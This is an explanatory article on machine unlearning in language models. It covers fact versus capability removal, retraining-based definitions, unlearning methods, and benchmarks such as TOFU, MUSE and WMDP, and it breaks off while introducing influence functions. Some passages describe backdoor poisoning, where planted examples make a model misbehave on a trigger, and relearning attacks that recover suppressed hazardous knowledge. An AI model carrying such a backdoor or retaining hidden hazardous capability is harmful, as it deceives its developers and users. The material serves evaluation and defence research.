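# Does a model that has forgotten a fact keep the reasoning it learned from it? Knowledge removal and capability removal in language models

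## What is the difference between removing a fact and removing a capability?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a piece of knowledge, a skill, or the influence of some of its training data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have widened the field, and researchers now use "unlearning" for deleting one person's records, a series of novels, a habit of abusive language, or the ability to help someone build a weapon.

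A date of birth is a fact, a single piece of information that a model can or cannot supply. The ability to plan a chemical synthesis is a capability, and a model that has it can handle problems that appear nowhere in its training text. Developers may want to remove either one and keep the other. Whether this is possible depends on how the two are connected inside the model.

### Facts and skills in the same weights

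A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A sentence naming the capital of France and a worked algebra problem adjust the same weights, and after enough training the network can both name capitals and do algebra. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, call this encoding entangled and say it makes specific facts difficult to inspect or update.

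In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, that could not be inferred from one another. To measure knowledge rather than memorised sentences, they tested the models on wordings that had not appeared in training for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their scores then stopped improving for a long stretch before they learned facts about individuals.

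During the flat stretch, the models were forming circuits in their attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. These circuits carry a person's name to the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table, and bring back the right attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that was already past this stage, the flat stretch disappeared. So even a model trained only on facts has general circuits for recall as well as the facts themselves. Deleting one person's birthplace should leave those circuits intact, but a model trained without any of the biographies would have had nothing to form them from.

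*The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work showing that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A". This suggests that what a person would count as one fact may correspond to several associations in the model's weights.

### What a deletion can leave behind

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a hospital's discharge letters without permission and now has to delete them. One letter records that a patient has epilepsy. Four things may survive the deletion.

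The diagnosis itself may remain in the weights even though the model stops giving it in answer to ordinary questions. This is suppression, whereas removal means that the information is gone from the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places a middle step between them, at which the internal trace is weaker but an attacker may still recover part of it. It describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

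Conclusions drawn from a fact may survive its removal as well. A model that has learned of the patient's epilepsy might also hold that the patient cannot drive, possibly independently of the diagnosis. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can produce information that was never in their training data, through inference as well as error. For that reason the paper, like the French data protection authority CNIL, calls for assessing what a model has stored by examining the model itself and not the training data. Which conclusions to remove along with a fact is partly a matter of choice. For example, someone removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether the model should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France.

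The letters also gave the model practice in reading clinical abbreviations and in reasoning from test results to a likely diagnosis. These skills are not about the patient, and a developer who deletes the letters may want to keep them.

Last, the model may still be able to infer the fact after it has been removed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a model retrained without one person's data but with the data of many similar people. When a user types in a few details about that person, perhaps public ones, the model generalises from the others to an output that reveals the person's health status. The person's record was successfully deleted, but the model can infer what it contained from knowledge that nobody asked the developer to delete.

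### The retrained model as the standard

Computer scientists have a precise definition of unlearning, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out in two forms. Write D for all the training data, F for the forget set, meaning the part of D that has to go, and R for the retain set, meaning the rest. Training on R alone gives the reference model, the one that would exist had F never gone in. Since training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of documents), R fixes a distribution over possible models and not one particular model. An unlearning method is exact if its results have the same distribution:

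distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

Developers of large models can rarely reach this, so most researchers accept an approximate form, in which the distance between the two distributions must not exceed some tolerance τ. They may measure the distance between weights or between behaviours. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one record can influence a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

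Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model is in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ both zero, this is exact unlearning again. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, whatever property an examiner looks for, unlearned models have it at most about 1.105 times as often as reference models do, and the other way round.

Nothing here requires the model to fail at questions about F. If the retrained model answers correctly, because the same information stands elsewhere in R or follows from general patterns, the unlearned model should answer correctly too. Triantafillou and colleagues make this exact with a memorisation score from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For a training example i,

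mem(i) = Pr[model trained on D gets i right] − Pr[model trained on D without i gets i right]

A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a memorisation score close to 1, because no model would call it a chair without having seen that label. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a cat scores close to 0. A companion measure, cross-influence, takes the same difference for another example j, which shows how much training on i helped with j. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if the examples in F score low on both measures, correct deletion changes nothing. If they score high on memorisation and low on cross-influence, the model loses only those examples. If they score high on both, the model also gets worse at other things.

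A private phone number fits the middle case. Skills belong with cross-influence, but a model may learn a skill from ten thousand examples, so that deleting all of them removes the skill even though deleting any single one changes nothing. A company that grants deletion requests one at a time could do so for years without the model losing a skill.

For this reason Triantafillou and colleagues want to use two terms. They call the definition above "untraining", because it reverses the effect of particular examples. They would reserve "unlearning" for a larger aim, in which the developer supplies some examples of a behaviour and the method must approximate a model that never trained on any example of it, listed or unlisted. They cite work on corrupted training data in which algorithms built for untraining failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted examples. There is also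 some evidence that removal can spread beyond the supplied examples, since other researchers found that a model made to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. Triantafillou and colleagues note that even the larger definition needs a set of training examples that one could in principle take out, and that a very general capability may have no such set. Their example is edge detection in images, which a network can learn from almost any picture.

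### When the forget set taught a skill

Yoon and colleagues argue that, under the retraining definition, unlearning F can require removing skills the model learned from it, a consequence many developers will not like. They define a derived capability as a competence that plausibly comes from training on F, alone or together with the rest of the data, and that works beyond the examples in F. If the reference model lacks such a capability, an unlearned model that is indistinguishable from the reference model must lack it too. A method that deletes the documents' contents and preserves the skill may be very useful, but on this view it is suppression, editing or alignment (shaping a model's behaviour to fit its developer's aims), and its inventors should describe it that way.

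Their main example is a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without authorisation. Showing that the model now refuses the original problems proves little, because the complaint is about the reasoning skill it gained. Poisoned training data is a clearer case. An attacker plants examples that teach a model to misbehave when it meets a trigger. If the model could no longer recite those examples but still responded to the trigger, nobody would say the poison had been deleted.

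The skill must be removed only to the extent that the reference model, which is trained without the disputed traces, lacks it. That model could presumably still do some mathematics, because the web is full of it. An unlearned model should therefore keep any capability the reference model has. How much of the skill the reference model lacks in a given case is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

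### The policy view

Many people who commission or build unlearning methods want certain content to be unavailable and everything useful to stay. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first gives the retraining definition, then sets it aside for language models because full retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot access the training data. It instead defines the goal as a model that no longer memorises content from the forget set F and preserves all other content. This goal treats derived capabilities differently from the retraining definition. A method that keeps a skill practised on F can count as a complete success, because the skill is not memorised content of F.

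Yoon and colleagues accept much of this. They write that preventing disclosure is often all an application needs, and they do not criticize people for pursuing it. They object to the shared name, because a reader cannot tell which guarantee a paper offers. They also observe that a policy goal has no natural boundary in the data. Someone has to decide whether "Forget Stephen King" covers his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films.

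They answer the complaint that nobody can afford a reference model at the scale of today's largest systems by saying that cost does not change the goal. In their view, researchers who cannot retrain should name a substitute and defend it: a smaller retraining study, a repeat of only the stage of training that used F, or the last saved version of the model from before F went in. This is sound advice, but some substitutes are harder to obtain or less reliable than others. A developer who added F in a late round of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) probably still has the earlier version. No such version exists if the data was scattered through the original training run, and a smaller model may never have acquired the skill in dispute.

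Others doubt that the reference model is the right standard even when one is available. It may produce plausible falsehoods in place of the deleted evidence, and it may still answer the forbidden questions using other sources. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but consider them irrelevant. They say unlearning promises only to remove one dataset's influence, not to make the model accurate or keep it from answering, and a developer who needs the model not to answer should ask for that explicitly.

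Bogen and colleagues raise a difficulty that this answer does not address. Retraining without F is the field's "gold standard", but someone must first decide what F includes. For example, should a model retrained without copyrighted Spiderman images also lose photographs of people in Spiderman costumes? The retrained model still draws Spiderman if F is too narrow, but it loses a great deal of other knowledge if F includes everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The retraining standard is exact once the forget set is fixed, but much of the disagreement over removing concepts and skills is about what that set should include.

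### Privacy, copyright and misuse

Which view is appropriate depends on why somebody wants the deletion, and the three usual reasons lead to different places.

Privacy requests come closest to the retraining definition, at least in theory. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to have their personal data erased in specified cases. Lawyers disagree on what that means for a model. Grasshoff and colleagues report that some legal scholars think Article 17 gives a person grounds to demand full retraining, whereas CNIL, the French data protection authority, advises that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, acknowledges in draft guidelines on web scraping that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.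 For sensitive data such as health records, it currently expects developers to use output filters, software that blocks certain answers, and accepts unlearning as a possible alternative if algorithms can one day guarantee deletion.

Developers tend to favour filters too. ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that, in replies to a British consultation, developers and industry bodies mostly called retraining impractical and wanted erasure handled in the finished application. In India, the Delhi High Court ruled in May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Experts told Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, that efforts with AI models should focus on preventing disclosure rather than on perfect erasure.

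The right remedy depends largely on the person's complaint. If they object that a company used their data without consent, hiding the answer does not help, because the model's weights still reflect that data. Bogen and colleagues add that such a person may have no complaint about inferences that a model draws from other people's properly obtained data. If someone instead fears exposure, a good filter may help them, but retraining without their data may not if the model can still infer the secret.

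American copyright law protects a work's expression but not its facts or ideas. An author who complains about copied output might therefore be satisfied with a model that could no longer reproduce a chapter, even if it could still state the plot or write better dialogue for having trained on the book. Deleting the original documents does not guarantee that the model can't reproduce protected material. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, which can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those images included people's holiday photographs of him. Output filters also retain information about what they block, since a filter must contain information about Spiderman to recognise him. And when a songwriter or author names a work to be removed, someone must still identify the forget set, the training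 data the model should unlearn. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied how to find the passages, quotations and near-duplicates behind a model's ability to reproduce a work, and reported that obvious text-matching approaches often produced forget sets that suppressed this ability only weakly.

When the concern is misuse, the target is a capability. A government worried about chemical weapons wants the model to be unable to help make them, whichever documents it learned from. Meeting the retraining standard is not enough, since a model could match its reference perfectly and remain dangerous. Bogen and colleagues observe that a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and that deleting high-school chemistry would not be worthwhile. The developer wants to remove a narrow capability while keeping the broader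 competence around it. This is harder because a user can paste the missing information into a prompt and have the model reason about it with the general skills the developer chose to keep.

Abusive language is a tendency to speak in a certain way, not a body of knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that the training objective for forgetting should therefore differ between the two.

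### The main methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, which raises the probability that the model assigns to a text. It lowers that probability for the texts in F by minimising the average of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of the text y after the prompt x. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the process has no natural stopping point and can wreck the whole model. Practitioners usually add a second term, with an adjustable weight, that rewards good performance on the retain set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list this term as a standard addition to many other methods too.

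Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, puts a brake on gradient ascent. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and it keeps only the rejected half, with the texts in F in that role. Its loss is

−(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log ρ)

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−t), β is a positive constant, and ρ is the probability of the text under the current model divided by its probability under the model before unlearning. Differentiating shows how the brake works. Each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). That factor is 1 at the outset, when ρ = 1. With β = 1 it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the text is a tenth as likely as before, and it goes on shrinking towards zero.

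Representation misdirection (RMU) alters a model's hidden representations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. It trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces representations pushed towards random values, which leaves little usable information for the later layers.

Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another. An editor might change a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and would want the change to hold when the question is rephrased. Editing starts from a known replacement, as Qiu and colleagues note, whereas unlearning doesn't have to replace the fact with anything.

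Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about F with "I don't know" or something similar. It is designed to change the model's response, not to remove the answer from the weights.

Data filtering removes unwanted text before training, so the resulting model is trained without F if the filter catches everything. Sharded training is a related method that takes less compute when F has to be deleted later. It divides the data into parts and saves versions of the model trained on only some of them, so the developer can retrain from a version that was not trained on F. The developer has to set this up before training, so it cannot be used on a model that was already trained without it.

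Researchers disagree about whether to classify gradient methods as removal or suppression. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention, placing gradient ascent and NPO under removal, and RMU and refusal training under suppression. Yoon and colleagues place both gradient ascent and NPO under suppression because they act on output probabilities, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* does the same with most gradient-based methods. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Ren and colleagues also discuss findings that methods intended for removal may only suppress in practice. A developer cannot tell from a method's purpose which has happened, and the usual tests may not reveal it either. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which apparent forgetting looked different once researchers changed the questions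 and prompted the models strategically.

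## How can one measure what a model still knows and can do after forgetting?

The usual way to check whether a model has forgotten something is to ask it questions about the forget set and score the answers. For free-text answers, researchers often use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. A score of 1 means that all of it appears. A drop from 0.98 before unlearning to 0.05 afterwards suggests that the model has lost the knowledge.

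### Why a low score proves little

A model that refuses every question or produces gibberish scores close to zero, even if the answers are still in its weights. A model that never saw the forget set usually scores higher. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this with questions about invented authors. Before training on these authors, the language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, probably because the correct answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so even a wrong guess shares many words with them. After training, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. An unlearned model that scores 0.05 is therefore not behaving like a model that never had the facts. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported that several older methods scored far below a model retrained without the forget set on the same questions, because their answers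 were mostly nonsense.

A model can also score low when its reply still contains the answer. In one case in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), negative preference optimisation cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20. The model had only rephrased its reply, which still contained the key term, "English". The paper calls this spurious unlearning.

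Correct answers can mislead as well, because the same fact may appear in the retain set. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget either news articles or Harry Potter material. They used software to break both text collections into single facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School", and found that about a third of the facts in each forget set were also in the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set would still learn these shared facts. Their counts for the news articles imply that a model unlearned by gradient ascent gave exact answers to about 17% of the questions on shared facts and about 5% of the others. Counting all of these answers as failures would wrongly fault the method for keeping facts it was supposed to leave alone.

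MUSE has only 100 questions for each forget set, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that these cover less than 1% of the facts in the news articles and about 7% of those in the books. On the 100 news questions, unlearning cut the number of exact answers by 45%, from 33 to 18. On the 69,609 questions they generated, the number fell by 21%, from 4,688 to 3,702. These counts are rough, since a manual check found that the software had extracted only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts accurately. Even so, a small test can make a method look about twice as effective as a large one does.

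### Comparison with a reference model

Comparing the unlearned model with a reference model, instead of with zero, partly solves all of these problems. TOFU makes such a reference easy to produce. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all 200 authors and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20. They made the reference model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the reference model can't have learned about the forgotten ones from elsewhere.

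The comparison rests on the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 produced a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. One correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones has romance instead. The truth ratio is

R = [average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer | question)^(1/length)

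where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer and length is the number of tokens in it. The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The paraphrase is there because training on one exact sentence inflates the probability of that sentence. If a model gives the correct answer 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, R is 0.5. A model with no idea should have an R somewhere near 1, depending on how plausible the wrong answers happen to be.

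Each model now has one truth ratio for every question on the forget set, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. For any value r, each model has some share of questions with a ratio of at most r. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two models' shares over all values of r. The test then gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality". Comparing a model trained on all the authors with a reference model on the 20-author forget set gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods they tried got above the usual threshold of 0.05 on the two-author forget set. Some did on the larger sets, but those models had become useless for other purposes.

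TOFU uses a second score, model utility, to detect that kind of damage. It combines ROUGE, answer probability and the truth ratio on three other sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single value near zero pulls the whole score down. Each set is less closely related to the forgotten material than the one before, and in one run performance fell most on the first and hardly at all on the last. But all three sets mostly test factual recall, so a model could lose much of its ability to reason without a large change in its utility score.

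A high p-value is also weak evidence that two models are alike. A forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, and by the usual approximation the two shares must differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough. The same imperfect method could therefore pass on a small forget set and fail on a large one only because the larger test is more sensitive.

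Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a more serious weakness. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. Gradient ascent on the two-author set raised a model's score from −20.73 to −5.03, but when they replaced the paraphrased answers with the original ones, the score was −31.05. The model could still recite original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A score of −5.03 still clearly fails the 0.05 standard, but anyone ranking methods by forget quality would have taken it for considerable progress.

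Their alternative, FADE, does not depend on a prepared list of answers. The researchers sample 100 answers to each question from each model and compute

FADE = average over the reference model's answers of log(p_ref ÷ p_unl) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(p_unl ÷ p_ref)

where p_ref and p_unl are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to the same answer. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Reference models that start from different random numbers also differ a little, so Cho and colleagues use the distance between such models as the realistic target. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came close to it. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the reference the longer it ran.

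When asked for the profession of one invented author's father, reference models, which were never trained on that author, guess videographer, dermatologist or massage therapist. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives". A model trained with preference optimisation most often replied that its understanding did not cover the subject, which a reference model would be unlikely to say. Such replies can also reveal what a developer has removed. Cho and colleagues note that if an image generator draws without any style only when asked for Van Gogh, a user can tell that somebody deleted Van Gogh.

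FADE counts a polite refusal as an error, but a refusal is enough if the developer promised only that users would not get the answer. Many evaluations leave out the comparison with a reference model. According to Yoon and colleagues, some later studies use TOFU without its reference model, and MUSE uses its own reference model to measure privacy leakage but not for its ROUGE scores. They add that RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, has no reference model, and that WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous subjects, measures only whether accuracy falls.

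### Questions with and without the text

A model that gives fewer correct answers may have lost a fact or the ability to reason about the subject. To separate the two, researchers can ask the same question closed-book, so that the model has to rely on memory, and open-book, with a text that contains the answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on data without text relevant to biological weapons. To test these models, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had it write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert was supposed to be able to answer from memory, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

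If a model fails a question closed-book but answers it open-book, with the fact supplied, it can still use the fact. It either lacks the fact or has it but does not state it. If the model fails both ways, it has lost more than the fact. Methods that scramble a model's hidden representations produce this result by design, because they also affect how the model processes the supplied text. Researchers should also run both tests on the original model, since a question it could not answer open-book before unlearning cannot show what unlearning changed.

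However, finding an answer in an abstract mostly requires reading. A harder test gives the model premises from which it has to work out the answer, and these can be rules that the tester has made up, so that memory cannot help. Suppose the tester defines a new operation, a ⊕ b = 2a + b, and asks for 3 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 4). The model has to work out that 1 ⊕ 4 is 6 and then that 2 × 3 + 6 is 12. If the original model gets such problems right and the unlearned one does not, forgotten facts about authors or viruses cannot explain the difference.

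Invented rules help isolate reasoning, as TOFU's invented authors help isolate memory, but not completely, because the model may still rely on memorised facts such as 2 × 3 = 6. A model that succeeds with abstract symbols may also no longer reason well about biology, so the rules should be close to the subject of the deletion. For example, a test could describe an imaginary enzyme that cuts a strand wherever two particular letters meet, and ask how many pieces result.

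### Multiple-choice questions that a model cannot guess

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but they overstate what a model knows if the options give the answer away. O'Brien and colleagues found this problem in the biology part of WMDP, a public test with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. One model's training data ended in December 2023, before WMDP's public release in March 2024, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

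To reduce this problem, the researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving a shortcut-resistant set of 868. The removed questions inflated scores even for models that lacked the knowledge. A model they trained on strictly filtered data got 49% of the removed questions right, against 35% of the remaining ones.

They also built a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester puts each of the four answers after the question separately, computes its probability with a correction for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. This cannot work for answers such as "both A and C", and the researchers excluded 197 questions for this or similar reasons, leaving 1,076. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not been made to forget anything, scored 72% on the full test, 65% on the shortcut-resistant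 set and 46% on the fill-in version.

Guessing explains only part of that drop. A model shown only the options may pick the right one because it recognises a true statement, so removing the question from the test also removes some evidence of what the model knows. In the fill-in version, a wrong answer in familiar words can score higher than a correct answer in unusual ones. A low fill-in score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, but a high one is better evidence of knowledge than a high score on the original test.

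A model trained on filtered data might also fail a test because it is not used to the format, if the filter removed exam questions along with dangerous papers. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 practice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two percentage points on the shortcut-resistant set, so the difference between them stayed almost the same.

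### Relearning tests

Better questions still measure only what a model does as it stands, and someone with access to the weights can change the model. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) accounts for this in its requirements for metrics, which it used to judge 12 existing ones on versions of a small Llama model. A good metric must distinguish models that have the target knowledge from models that do not. Its value should not jump back toward its level before unlearning after a harmless change such as quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. If someone retrains the unlearned model on the forgotten material, the score should recover no faster than a reference model's would.

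In a relearning test, a tester briefly retrains the unlearned model on some of what it was supposed to forget. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, but the tester can judge the speed only by comparing it with that of a reference model given the same retraining. The retraining may also teach the facts again or supply clues from which the model can deduce them, in which case recovery would not show that the knowledge had remained.

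Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the year, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

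I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights after training, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts, such as dates, that cannot be worked out from one another and divide them at random into two groups, T and V. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on T, and test it on V. If accuracy on V rises, the information must have been in the weights already, and the retraining has only undone a general tendency not to output it.

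Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. The model unlearned the facts as ordinary prose and then had to answer multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format would not hide what it knew. There were 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The result is a recovery rate:

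recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, at strengths where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. The methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, representation misdirection (RMU), and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU damaged the model badly, much of the lost accuracy came back.

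A model that guesses among four options scores about 25%, so its recovery rate is at least about 25% even if it knows nothing. Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset consists of random birth years for invented people, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning. On this dataset, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, not far above what guessing would produce. Facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. TOFU and MUSE both use fine-tuned models, so methods may look more effective on them than they would be in practice, although Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

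The birth years also provided a control. A model that had never seen any of them before being retrained on T reached at most 31.2% on V, slightly above chance, so the facts in T reveal little about those in V. In another check, the researchers taught a model birth years in the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some people's birth years and keep others'. Its accuracy on the suppressed ones was 35%, and retraining soon raised it to 83%.

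If the facts recover, that is strong evidence that the model had only suppressed them. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that they were removed, because a method might hide each fact in its own way, so that undoing the suppression of some would not restore the others. Deeb and Roger note that their design cannot test a capability such as coding, because practice on some coding problems helps with others, and a skill cannot be divided into parts that give no clue to one another. To test for a skill, one has to compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a reference model does.

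### Audits of hidden representations

One can also look for traces of the forgotten data inside the model without retraining it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) does this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about a text from the model's hidden representation of it. Here, they predict whether the text came from the forget set. If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the representation contains that information.

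They compare the original model with the unlearned one. Let Y be the yes-or-no label for membership of the forget set, B the original model's representation of a text, and U the unlearned model's. What each representation reveals about Y consists of a part peculiar to that model and a part that both share:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

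Goel and colleagues call the information that only B has "unlearned knowledge", because the unlearned model has lost it, and the information both models have "residual knowledge". To estimate residual knowledge, they train one probe on each model under a constraint that pushes the probes to make the same predictions, then measure how well the two probes together predict Y. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so residual knowledge lies between 0 and 1 bit.

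For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the residual was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after negative preference optimisation and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had a residual of 0.002 bits. Attacks that try to restore the knowledge tended to succeed more when the residual was higher. For retraining attacks on this model, success had a correlation of 0.60 with the residual and 0.41 with a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

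The probe detects that a question came from the forget set, not that the model still holds the answer. A model might represent a question about an invented author as familiar without storing the father's profession anywhere. That familiarity may already be a problem in a privacy audit, since it reveals whose data the developer used, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the fact is gone. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that something remains, but a low value cannot rule it out.

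RMU had the lowest residual of the five methods in this audit, but in Deeb and Roger's experiments retraining brought back most of what RMU had seemed to remove, including the birth years learned by fine-tuning. The models and datasets differ, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. The likely reason for the difference is that RMU is designed to disrupt hidden representations, which are all that a probe measures, while the weights behind them may have changed very little. Deeb and Roger make the same criticism of probes in general, because probes score poorly on RMU models that users can still trick into answering.

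### Tests of derived capabilities

The measures so far test for facts, or for traces of the documents that contained them, so a skill learned from the forget set needs its own test. Yoon and colleagues recommend new tasks that require the skill but reuse nothing from the deleted data. For mathematical reasoning traces, the test would use unfamiliar types of problem, and for poisoned data it would count how often the trigger still works. Yoon and colleagues distinguish these tests from ordinary checks of usefulness, in which a higher score is always better. Here the model should match the reference model, and a higher score can be a sign that it has kept the skill.

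In an example with invented numbers, a developer deletes a collection of worked solutions and measures three models on recall of facts in the collection and on a related skill.

| Accuracy (invented numbers) | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts in the forget set | 90% | 10% | 12% |
| Related skill, on new problems | 70% | 68% | 55% |

On recall, the unlearned model is two points below a model that never saw the collection, so the facts look gone. On the skill, the original model is 15 points better than the reference, and those 15 points are what the model owes to the forget set. Unlearning has removed 2 of them and left 13. As a formula,

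share remaining = (unlearned − reference) ÷ (original − reference)

which gives 13 ÷ 15, or 87%, for the skill and about −3% for recall. The small negative value means that the model does slightly worse than one that never had the facts.

By the retraining standard, the deletion has largely failed to remove the skill. Without the reference column, the same results would look excellent, because recall has collapsed and the skill has barely changed. If the skill had dropped to 45%, the share remaining would be negative, and the method would have damaged abilities that the model had not learned from the collection.

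Measuring such differences reliably takes a large test. With 100 problems for each model, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could account for much of it. With 1,000 problems, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The formula is also unreliable when the original and reference models score almost the same, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Training several reference models from different random starting points, as Cho and colleagues do, shows how much of a gap is ordinary variation between training runs.

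Unlearning can also distort the result, because it usually includes extra training on the retain set, which may itself improve the skill. Some of the 13 points would then come from permitted data. A tester can check this by giving the reference model the same extra training and seeing whether its score rises above 55%.

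## Do models learn facts and reasoning from the same training documents?

How much reasoning ability a model loses when a fact is deleted depends partly on whether it learned both from the same documents. The direct test is to retrain the model without each document in turn and see which answers change. That would take too much computation for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect instead, usually with influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017.

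### Estimating the effect of one document

An influence function estimates how an answer's probability would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, θ the model's weights, and L(x, θ) its loss on document x, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Then

influence of x on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

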